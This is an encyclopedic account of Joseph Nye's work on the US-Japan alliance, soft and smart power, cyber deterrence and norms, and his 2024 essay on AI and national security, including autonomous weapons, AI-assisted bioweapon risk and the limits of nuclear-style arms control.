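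The alliance soon faced a crisis when three American servicemen raped a twelve-year-old girl in September 1995 in Okinawa, which hosts many of the American bases. Huge protests followed. But Japan kept the alliance at the centre of its new defence plan and promised about $25 billion over five years to support American forces. In April 1996 Clinton and the Japanese prime minister, Ryutaro Hashimoto, declared the security treaty the basis of stability in the region, and officials began to work out how Japan would help in a crisis. Nye's initiative was one cause of this, but Japan also had other reasons to want American protection. The dispute over North Korea's nuclear programme had nearly led to war in 1994, and China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan a month before the declaration.

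Critics called the deployment outdated. In *The Pentagon's Ossified Strategy*, a 1995 article in Foreign Affairs, Chalmers Johnson and E. B. Keehn accused the Defense Department of acting as if nothing essential had changed in East Asia. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said that rich allies were getting a free ride. It wanted the troops out within five years, with smaller forces on Guam and a looser arrangement with Japan. Nye replied that Japan paid so much towards the bases that keeping troops there cost less than keeping them in the United States. That is a good answer only if the alternative was to bring the troops home rather than disband them, and it does not address the bases' effect on Okinawa. The later growth of Chinese military power made the deployment look wiser, although the report had not been mainly about China.

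Nye later used Japan as an example of soft power. Its security treaty with the United States was unpopular at first, but the public came to like it over several decades, and Japanese politicians began to take it for granted in their plans. The attraction grew out of military protection, so hard and soft power are difficult to separate in this case.

### Dean of the Kennedy School

Nye returned to Harvard in 1995 and was dean of the Kennedy School until 2004. He worked to bring more women onto the faculty and created the Women and Public Policy Program, a research centre. In a Kennedy School tribute, Douglas Elmendorf, a later dean, credited him with making leadership central to the teaching and with broadening the school's mission beyond improving governments to include training people to serve the public through civil society and business. Nye also studied leadership himself, and in *The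 Powers to Lead* (2008) he applied soft power to individuals and organisations.

### Iraq and smart power

In *The Paradox of American Power* (2002), Nye argued against the many commentators who by 2000 had stopped worrying about American decline and thought that the United States was strong enough to do as it liked. He compared world politics to a game of three-dimensional chess, in which a player who looked only at the top board would lose. The United States dominated the top board, which was military power. On the middle board, economics, it had to bargain with Europe, Japan and others. On the bottom board were problems that cross borders, such as terrorism, disease and climate change, which nobody controlled.

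In 2002 Nye spoke at an army conference in Washington where a general asked Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, what he thought of soft power. Rumsfeld said he did not understand what it meant. After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Nye explained the concept at length in *Soft Power* (2004).

Nye argued that the United States had made the occupation of Iraq more expensive by the way it went to war. In 15 of the 24 countries in a Gallup International poll, the most common answer was that American foreign policy had made people think worse of the United States. Other governments were reluctant to send troops or money without the approval of the United Nations. Nye denied that Europeans simply disliked using force, since 75 percent of the French and 63 percent of Germans had supported its use before the 1991 war to free Kuwait.

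In 2003 Nye developed the term "smart power", meaning a strategy that combines hard and soft power, to correct some readers who thought he was offering attraction as a substitute for force. His model was the Cold War, when American forces deterred a Soviet attack while American ideas undermined communism. He accepted that only force had ended the Taliban's alliance with al-Qaeda in 2001. In 2007 he and Richard Armitage, a former deputy secretary of state, led a commission that popularised the term. Hillary Clinton used it at her confirmation hearing as secretary of state in 2009.

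That year Nye complained that the United States spent about 500 times as much on its military as on broadcasting and exchange programmes. He gave no formula for a better balance, saying instead that leaders needed "contextual intelligence", a sense of which tools suit the situation. But he also defined smart power as the *successful* combination of hard and soft power, so nobody can tell whether a strategy is smart until it has worked.

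China took up soft power more eagerly than Washington did. President Hu Jintao told the Communist Party congress in 2007 that China needed to invest in it, and the government spent billions of dollars on broadcasting and on Confucius Institutes, which teach Chinese language and culture abroad. Nye told Chinese officials that most soft power comes from civil society and that propaganda does not attract anyone. In a lecture at Peking University, he mentioned the harassment of the artist Ai Weiwei. The dean of the School of Marxism thanked him at length in Chinese, and a friend later told Nye that the dean had also warned the students that Nye's use of the concept was "overly political".

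### Objections and replies

Leslie Gelb, a former president of the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote in 2009 that soft power "now seems to mean almost everything", since armies and money can win friends too. Nye replied that Gelb had confused resources with behaviour. When the American military brought relief to Indonesia after the 2004 tsunami, Indonesians' opinion of the United States improved. The resource was military, but it worked by attraction. This is a sound reply, though it means that one can tell which kind of power a resource has produced only by finding out how other people reacted.

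A country's attractiveness is hard to measure. Nye relied on opinion polls, which he considered an imperfect but useful first approximation. Sceptics said that governments cooperate out of self-interest, whatever the polls show. Nye answered that cooperation is a matter of degree. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, had his own reasons to help the United States against al-Qaeda, but Nye thought he would have helped more if Pakistanis had liked America better. This is plausible but cannot be tested.

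The political scientist Janice Bially Mattern argued that attraction can itself coerce. After September 11, George W. Bush told other countries that they were either with the United States or with the terrorists. He did not threaten them with bombs or sanctions, but a government that refused would look like a friend of terrorists. Mattern called this representational force. Nye accepted that soft power could do harm. He wrote that "it is not necessarily better to twist minds than to twist arms", and that Osama bin Laden had used soft power to recruit the September 11 hijackers. That does not settle whether Bush was attracting other countries or threatening them. A government that gave in because it feared being labelled a friend of terrorists was responding to a threat, so Bush's statement seems better described as hard power.

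In 2017 Christopher Walker and Jessica Ludwig of the National Endowment for Democracy, a foundation funded by Congress, proposed the name "sharp power" for Russian and Chinese influence through manipulation and censorship. They thought calling it "soft power" made it sound harmless. Nye accepted the new name in 2018 but classed sharp power as a form of hard power, because it depends on deception. He used openness as the test, counting a state broadcaster's open work abroad as soft power but not the secret control of foreign radio stations. He also warned democracies not to copy such methods, because doing so would damage their credibility.

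### The second Trump administration

In 2017 Donald Trump's budget director proposed a "hard power budget" that would have cut the State Department and the US Agency for International Development (USAID) by nearly 30 percent. In 2025 the Trump administration dismantled USAID. Trump also threatened to take Greenland from Denmark, a NATO ally, and to retake the Panama Canal. Nye told the Harvard Kennedy School that this was "thinking about America alone" rather than America first. He still expected American soft power to recover, because a country whose press can criticise its government attracts people abroad. It had recovered after the Vietnam War, during which foreign protesters against American policy sang "We Shall Overcome", an anthem of the American civil rights movement.

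His last article with Keohane appeared after his death, in the July/August 2025 issue of Foreign Affairs. In *The End of the Long American Century*, Keohane and Nye (2025) applied asymmetrical interdependence to Trump's tariffs. They agreed with Trump that a trade deficit gives a country leverage. China sold the United States about three times as much as it bought, so it had more sales to lose and fewer American goods to tax in return. But China could also punish companies such as Apple and Boeing, or cut off rare minerals. A truce in October 2025 soon supported this caution, as China suspended some of its limits on rare-earth exports and the United States lowered some tariffs.

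Keohane and Nye complained that Trump was wasting this leverage and ignoring attraction. They admitted that his threats had already won concessions, but they argued that allies who come to see the United States as an unreliable bully will cooperate more slowly and depend on it less when they can. The Soviet Union had to send troops into Budapest in 1956 and Prague in 1968 to keep its allies in line, while NATO held together without such force. In a 2024 Gallup survey of 133 countries, the United States was ahead of China in 81, and they expected that lead to shrink if Trump carried on.

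Keohane and Nye's point about dependence is stronger than their point about attraction. If allies trade less with the United States, it loses leverage over them whether or not they like the country. The claim that soft power often prevails in the long run is harder to test because Keohane and Nye did not say how long that would take.

Soft-power rankings do not settle the question. The consultancy Brand Finance still put the United States first in 2026, with China second, after a year of the policies Nye had condemned. An International Monetary Fund index for 2021 had put South Korea first and the United States seventh. Henne (2026), in *That's not what soft power is…*, argued that such rankings measure resources, not power. He was responding to a ranking by the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, which put the United States and Britain at the top based on where world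 leaders had studied. Henne thought the data useful, but argued that a president with an American degree does not necessarily do what the American government wants. In his view, power depends on how one state's actions affect another, so degrees, aid and good poll results are at most preconditions for it.

Nye had made much the same point in 1990, when he wrote that the proof of power is a change in what states do, but he did not always apply this standard. In 2019 he cited polls and the Soft Power 30, a ranking by the consultancy Portland, as evidence that American soft power had declined under Trump. By Henne's standard, the polls and ranking showed only that the United States had become less attractive.

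Henne also considers the term "sharp power" unnecessary, provided people stop calling every non-military form of influence soft power. In his research on religion in foreign policy, he found that religious appeals seldom worked and more often caused tension and confusion, even when they came from Saudi Arabia, which seems to have abundant religious resources. He wants people who believe in soft power to test whether the strengths measured by data like the university ranking lead to real influence.

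## Writing on cyber conflict and artificial intelligence, 2010–2025

In *The Future of Power* (2011), Nye argued that power was spreading from governments to companies, criminals and small groups. He considered cyberspace a perfect example, because almost anyone can attack a computer network, while only a rich state can build a fleet of aircraft carriers. He also thought governments understood this technology about as poorly as they had once understood the atomic bomb. *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?* (2011) argued that cyber strategy had been developing for about as long as nuclear strategy had by 1960, but that its ideas were only about as advanced as those of nuclear strategists in 1950.

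### Nuclear lessons

Nye began with the weaknesses of the comparison between cyber and nuclear weapons. Cyber attacks do not threaten human existence. Martin Libicki, a RAND analyst, had pointed out that losing computer networks might return a country to the economy of the 1990s, while a major nuclear war could return it to the Stone Age. Nobody can miss a nuclear explosion, but hostile code can sit unnoticed in a power grid for years, and investigators may never prove who put it there. Terrorists would struggle to get plutonium, but they can cheaply rent a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Private companies also own most of the internet, and even the American military sent 90 percent of its telephone and internet traffic over civilian networks.

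Nye thought nuclear history did offer a lesson for cyber strategy in how governments learn, the subject of his 1987 theory of nuclear learning. Their first strategies go out of date quickly. In 1946 Bernard Brodie and other strategists assumed that atomic bombs would stay scarce and concluded that a country needed only enough of them to strike back. The hydrogen bomb then made destructive power almost unlimited and warheads small enough for one missile to carry several. Nye thought the World Wide Web had upset early cyber strategy in a similar way. It increased the number of internet users from a few million in the early 1990s to about two billion in 2011, all dependent on a system whose designers had paid little attention to security.

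Early nuclear and cyber strategists had little evidence to work with. In the 1960s a young Pentagon analyst told an officer, "General, I have fought just as many nuclear wars as you have." Cyber strategists could study frequent small attacks by hackers, but nobody had yet seen a cyber war, which Nye defined as hostile action in cyberspace whose effects amplify or equal major physical violence.

His lesson about civilian uses came partly from his own time in office. The US government had promoted nuclear energy abroad in the 1950s, which created a lobby for it, and the bodies meant to control the technology ended up promoting it. When Carter tried to slow the use of plutonium, the industry and its allies in Congress fought him. Nye expected similar trouble in cyberspace, because companies own what the government wants to protect. Competition limits how much they spend on security, and they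 hide break-ins that might hurt their share price.

Speed also makes control harder. A Soviet missile attack would have given an American president about 30 minutes' warning. In a cyber attack, Nye wrote, a computer might have 300 milliseconds to disarm hostile software after detecting it. Nobody can consult the White House in that time, so officials have to decide in advance what the machine may do by itself.

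The United States and the Soviet Union each learned about the dangers of nuclear weapons separately before they cooperated. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, recalled that he could not sleep for several days after he learned the facts about the weapons. American leaders drew similar conclusions from their own tests, but the two governments did not jointly declare that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" until 1985. Their first formal agreements did not limit their own arsenals. The test ban of 1963 was partly an environmental measure, and the Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968 restricted other countries. Nye therefore advised governments to begin cyber arms control by cooperating against criminals and terrorists, for instance by accepting a duty to help trace attacks that crossed their territory. Russia wanted a broader treaty that included a ban on planting malicious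 code, but Nye doubted that it could be verified.

This forecast was half right. The first United Nations treaty on the subject, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, deals with crime. But a government may benefit from its own criminals robbing foreigners, whereas a third party that gets a nuclear bomb endangers every existing nuclear power. Russia arrested members of the REvil extortion gang in January 2022 after American requests, but this cooperation ended when Russia invaded Ukraine a few weeks later.

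### Four ways to prevent an attack

Many analysts thought deterrence could not work in cyberspace because attackers hide their identity. After thieves took 76 million customers' addresses from JPMorgan Chase, for example, many people blamed Russia, but the US Justice Department later identified a criminal gang. In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace*, Nye (2016) replied that attribution is a matter of degree. Intelligence agencies can often be fairly sure who was responsible even when they cannot prove it in court, and the attacker never knows how much they have found out. He also thought people had taken the wrong lesson from the Cold War, because nuclear deterrence has to work every time, while deterring hackers, like deterring burglars, is useful even if it sometimes fails. He described four ways to deter cyberattacks.

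The first is punishment, which does not have to involve computers. In May 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese officers for stealing trade secrets, and in the summer of 2015 it threatened sanctions. That September Xi Jinping and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would steal intellectual property online for commercial advantage. Nye left open whether the promise would change what Chinese hackers did. By late 2018 American officials were saying China had broken it.

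Denial means making an attack fail or look pointless. A country can stockpile spare transformers for its power grid, and a military can keep teaching navigation by the stars in case it loses satellite positioning. Denial works even when the attacker is unknown. It stops many criminals, but Nye accepted that a major intelligence agency would eventually get through most defences.

Entanglement deters attackers because they would also hurt themselves. Chinese officers once urged their government to sell some of its dollar holdings to punish the United States for selling arms to Taiwan. The central bank objected that China would also lose heavily, and the government sided with the bank. Nye reasoned that a Chinese attack on the American power grid would also hurt China. This applies the argument of *Power and Interdependence* to cyberattacks, and it has the same limit: a country such as North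 Korea trades so little that it has little to lose.

Norms deter governments because breaking them damages a government's reputation and therefore its soft power. American commanders treated small nuclear weapons as normal equipment in the 1950s, and a taboo against using them developed later. Nye proposed a similar taboo on attacking certain targets with cyber weapons, such as civilian power and water systems in peacetime. He did not think governments could ban the weapons themselves, because a single line of code may separate a weapon from a harmless program and anyone can recreate a deleted stockpile. A United Nations group of experts backed this focus on targets in July 2015, and the leaders of the G20 countries endorsed its report.

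Some purists count only punishment and denial as deterrence, which excludes entanglement. Nye called the dispute mainly semantic, but it matters for policy. If China refrains from attacking the American grid because an attack would hurt its own exporters, it is not responding to an American threat or defence, and the United States can do little to strengthen that restraint in a crisis. In a University of Reading thesis, Jasper found that retaliation, denial and entanglement all lacked the capability, credibility and communication needed to change attackers' behaviour, and proposed a more active defence.

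The evidence since then is mixed. No state has launched the catastrophic attack that officials have warned of since the 1990s, and entanglement may be part of the reason. Below that level, deterrence has often failed. Obama warned Vladimir Putin in September 2016 about interfering in the American election, and his officials claimed success when the hacking seemed to slow, though critics thought Russia had already got most of what it wanted. Entanglement also did not prevent preparations for a larger attack. In early 2024 American agencies said that a Chinese group known as Volt Typhoon had broken into power, water and communications systems so that it could disrupt them in a future conflict.

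In 2018 the US military adopted "persistent engagement", a policy of continually disrupting hackers rather than waiting for them to strike. In *Deterrence in cyberspace*, published in The Strategist, Nye included the doctrine in his account of deterrence as a way to make attacks less worthwhile, but argued that policymakers still needed entanglement and norms.

### The work on norms

Nye helped to draft such norms as a member of the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, which two think tanks set up in 2017. It first proposed that nobody should damage the "public core" of the internet, the shared systems that route traffic and translate names into addresses. Its final report, in November 2019, listed eight norms, including protection for elections and bans on tampering with products before sale and hijacking other people's devices for botnets. Several applied to companies and private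 hackers as well as states. France had already included protections for the public core and elections in its 2018 Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, which the United States joined in 2021 but Russia and China did not.

Norms of this kind are hard to enforce. A Russian expert helped write the 2015 United Nations report. Five months after the report, hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers for several hours, and the United States eventually indicted Russian military intelligence officers for the attack.

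Nye answered such disappointments by pointing to how long nuclear cooperation had taken. After the 2016 election, he wrote in *Controlling Cyber Conflict* that states had needed about two decades to reach their first nuclear agreements and that cyberspace was now "at about the two-decade mark". He counted from the late 1990s, when economies and armies came to depend on the internet. But in 2011 he had counted from the invention of the Web, and had also suggested that two decades had passed and cooperation might be near. Because the starting date can be moved, the comparison can always make agreement look due. In October 2025, the Stimson Center (2025) was still urging governments to agree on what "sovereignty" and "use of force" mean in cyberspace.

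### The 2024 essay on artificial intelligence

Nye was a co-chair of the Aspen Strategy Group, a circle of former officials, academics, businesspeople and journalists that has met every summer for four decades to discuss one problem of national security. The topic in 2024 was artificial intelligence. Project Syndicate published his short essay on the meeting, *AI and National Security*, that July. The essay also opens the group's collection of papers from the meeting, *Intelligent Defense* (2024), whose other contributors included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a Google executive and a retired general.

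Nye was not an expert on AI, and in much of the essay he passes on what others had told him. In the full text, published by Arab News as *AI demands new thinking when it comes to national security*, he reports that AI could help to sort intelligence, improve early warning and logistics, and check computer code for weaknesses, but could also make errors or help attackers break into networks. Some experts feared that machines much cleverer than people would end up controlling them, and their estimates of when such machines might arrive ranged from a few years to a few decades. Nye did not choose between these estimates, but he thought existing AI was dangerous enough to need more attention.

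The experts at Aspen also agreed that China was a year or two behind the United States. They noted that it had plenty of data and young engineers, but that American export controls kept it from buying the most advanced chips and the Dutch machines that make them. Joe Biden and Xi had agreed the previous autumn to hold talks on AI, but the group had little optimism about arms control. Its main conclusion was that governments had to move faster.

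Nye gave more of his own views on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person approving each shot. Diplomats at the United Nations had failed for over a decade to agree on a ban. Since 2012 the Pentagon's directive has called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can allow a weapon to fire without individual approval. Nye was therefore not quite accurate when he wrote that the Pentagon had long required a human "in the loop" before a weapon fired.

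Nye thought keeping a human in the loop was sometimes impossible, because nobody has time to approve each shot against incoming missiles. In Ukraine, Russian jamming cut the link between drones and their operators, so the Ukrainians programmed some drones to make the final decision themselves. Nye wanted humans "on the loop". The phrase usually means that a person watches the weapon and can stop it, but he meant that humans should write tight limits into the code beforehand, the same answer he had given in 2011 to the problem of the 300 milliseconds. Nobody can watch or stop a jammed drone, so limits set in advance are the only control left, and they work only if the programmers have foreseen the situation.

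### The $100,000 virus

Nye called biological attack using AI one of the technology's most frightening dangers. When countries banned biological weapons in 1972, many people thought such weapons were of little use because the disease could spread back to the side that released it. Nye feared that new biological techniques might let attackers target one group and spare another. Some terrorists would not care whom they killed. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin, a nerve gas. Nye wrote that a modern cult could use AI to develop a virus, which, unlike sarin, would spread from person to person.

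To show how cheap this might be, he quoted a RAND study saying that reviving a dangerous virus similar to smallpox could cost as little as $100,000, while a complex vaccine could cost over $1 billion. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), the final version of the study, gives the $100,000 figure as the marginal cost "for a university laboratory". Nye's quotation omits this condition, perhaps because he used an earlier version.

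RAND's source was work at the University of Alberta, where a team rebuilt the extinct horsepox virus from pieces of DNA. According to Scientific American's *Scientists Re-created an Extinct Virus*, the work cost about $100,000 "plus labor", and the virus was no threat to people or even to horses. In CIDRAP's *Canadian group creates poxvirus, prompting dual-use discussion*, one specialist said that it "shouldn't surprise anyone". Expert virologists did the work years before today's AI models existed, so the figure shows that making viruses had become cheap for people who already knew how, but it is not evidence about AI. In the summer of 2024, a column in The Japan Times, citing RAND's president, said that for less than $100,000 it might now be possible to use AI to develop a virus that could kill millions.

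The RAND study also tested whether AI helped people plan a biological attack, but Nye did not mention the result. Mouton and colleagues had twelve teams of three researchers play attackers and spend seven weeks on their plans. Eight teams had a language model and the internet, and four had only the internet. Experts scored the plans on a nine-point scale. Plans made with AI averaged 0.22 points lower, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment was small, could detect only a difference of about one point or more, and used models from the summer of 2023.

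Later models gave Nye's warning stronger support than the evidence he had cited. In April 2025 OpenAI said its models were close to being able to give novices substantial help in creating biological threats. The next month Anthropic tightened the safeguards on Claude Opus 4, after trials in which people using it did about 2.5 times as well on tasks related to acquiring a biological weapon as people without it. In August 2026 RAND proposed nine measures against biological attacks, including controls on biological tools and data and on the materials for a weapon. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) noted that RAND now treats public health preparedness as a form of deterrence, which in Nye's terms is deterrence by denial.

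### How far the nuclear precedent goes

Nye ended with nuclear nonproliferation, the precedent he knew best. During the Cold War, countries had agreed on the Nonproliferation Treaty, accepted inspections, and in 1978 promised restraint in exporting the most sensitive nuclear technology. He thought this suggested "some paths for AI, though there are obvious differences", but he did not say what they were.

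His old colleague Graham Allison had taken the comparison further. In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), Kissinger and Allison asked whether AI would let small groups kill on a scale once possible only for great powers, and whether it might undermine nuclear deterrence. In *The National Insecurity of AI*, his paper for the Aspen collection, Allison reported that many people considered talks with China a "fool's errand" while American strategists were still confused. He answered that the United States and the Soviet Union had been among the deadliest adversaries in history and had not understood their new technology either, yet had found common interests. Both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, and each wanted the other to keep firm control of its weapons. So when the United States developed electronic locks for its warheads, it had an interest in the Soviet Union having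 them too.

Yet Allison also thought the differences between AI and nuclear weapons mattered more than the similarities. Governments invented and owned the bomb and employed the people who understood it, whereas private companies build AI, compete fiercely over it and decide for themselves which risks to take. Allison dismissed proposals to nationalise AI companies as "sheer fantasy". His case for talks still holds, because two rivals can share an interest in avoiding accidents whoever owns the technology. In November 2024, four months after Nye's essay, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was brief and had no means of enforcement, but it reflected the kind of shared interest Allison had in mind.

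Inspection is a harder problem. International inspectors can weigh uranium, seal containers and notice when some is missing, but they cannot prove that a trained AI model has no other copies, because it is a file that its owner can copy in minutes. Nye had said much the same about cyber weapons in 2016, when he called it virtually impossible to verify that a state had no stockpile. By his reasoning, a treaty limiting who may possess AI models would also fail.

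Chips fit the nuclear precedent better. Training the strongest models takes huge numbers of advanced chips, only a few companies can make them, and customs officers can stop them at a border. Chip controls resemble the suppliers' guidelines of 1978 more than the treaty. Like the guidelines, they cannot recover what has already spread, and they last only as long as the suppliers want them to. In December 2025 Donald Trump agreed to let the American company Nvidia sell China its H200 chips, which earlier rules had kept out.

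The Aspen estimate that China lagged by one to two years soon became outdated. By late 2026 the best downloadable models were Chinese, and they were only some months behind the strongest public American ones. The leading laboratories also had better models that they had not released, so the real gap may have been larger. Either way, anyone with enough computers could run capable models, and export rules could not recall models that had already been released.

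The pessimism at Aspen about arms control has held up better. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised shared warnings about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, The Next Web reported that month. It makes sense for companies to sign alongside governments, since companies own the technology. But the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. By contrast, the fifteen nuclear exporters that agreed on common guidelines in the 1970s included both the United States and the Soviet Union.
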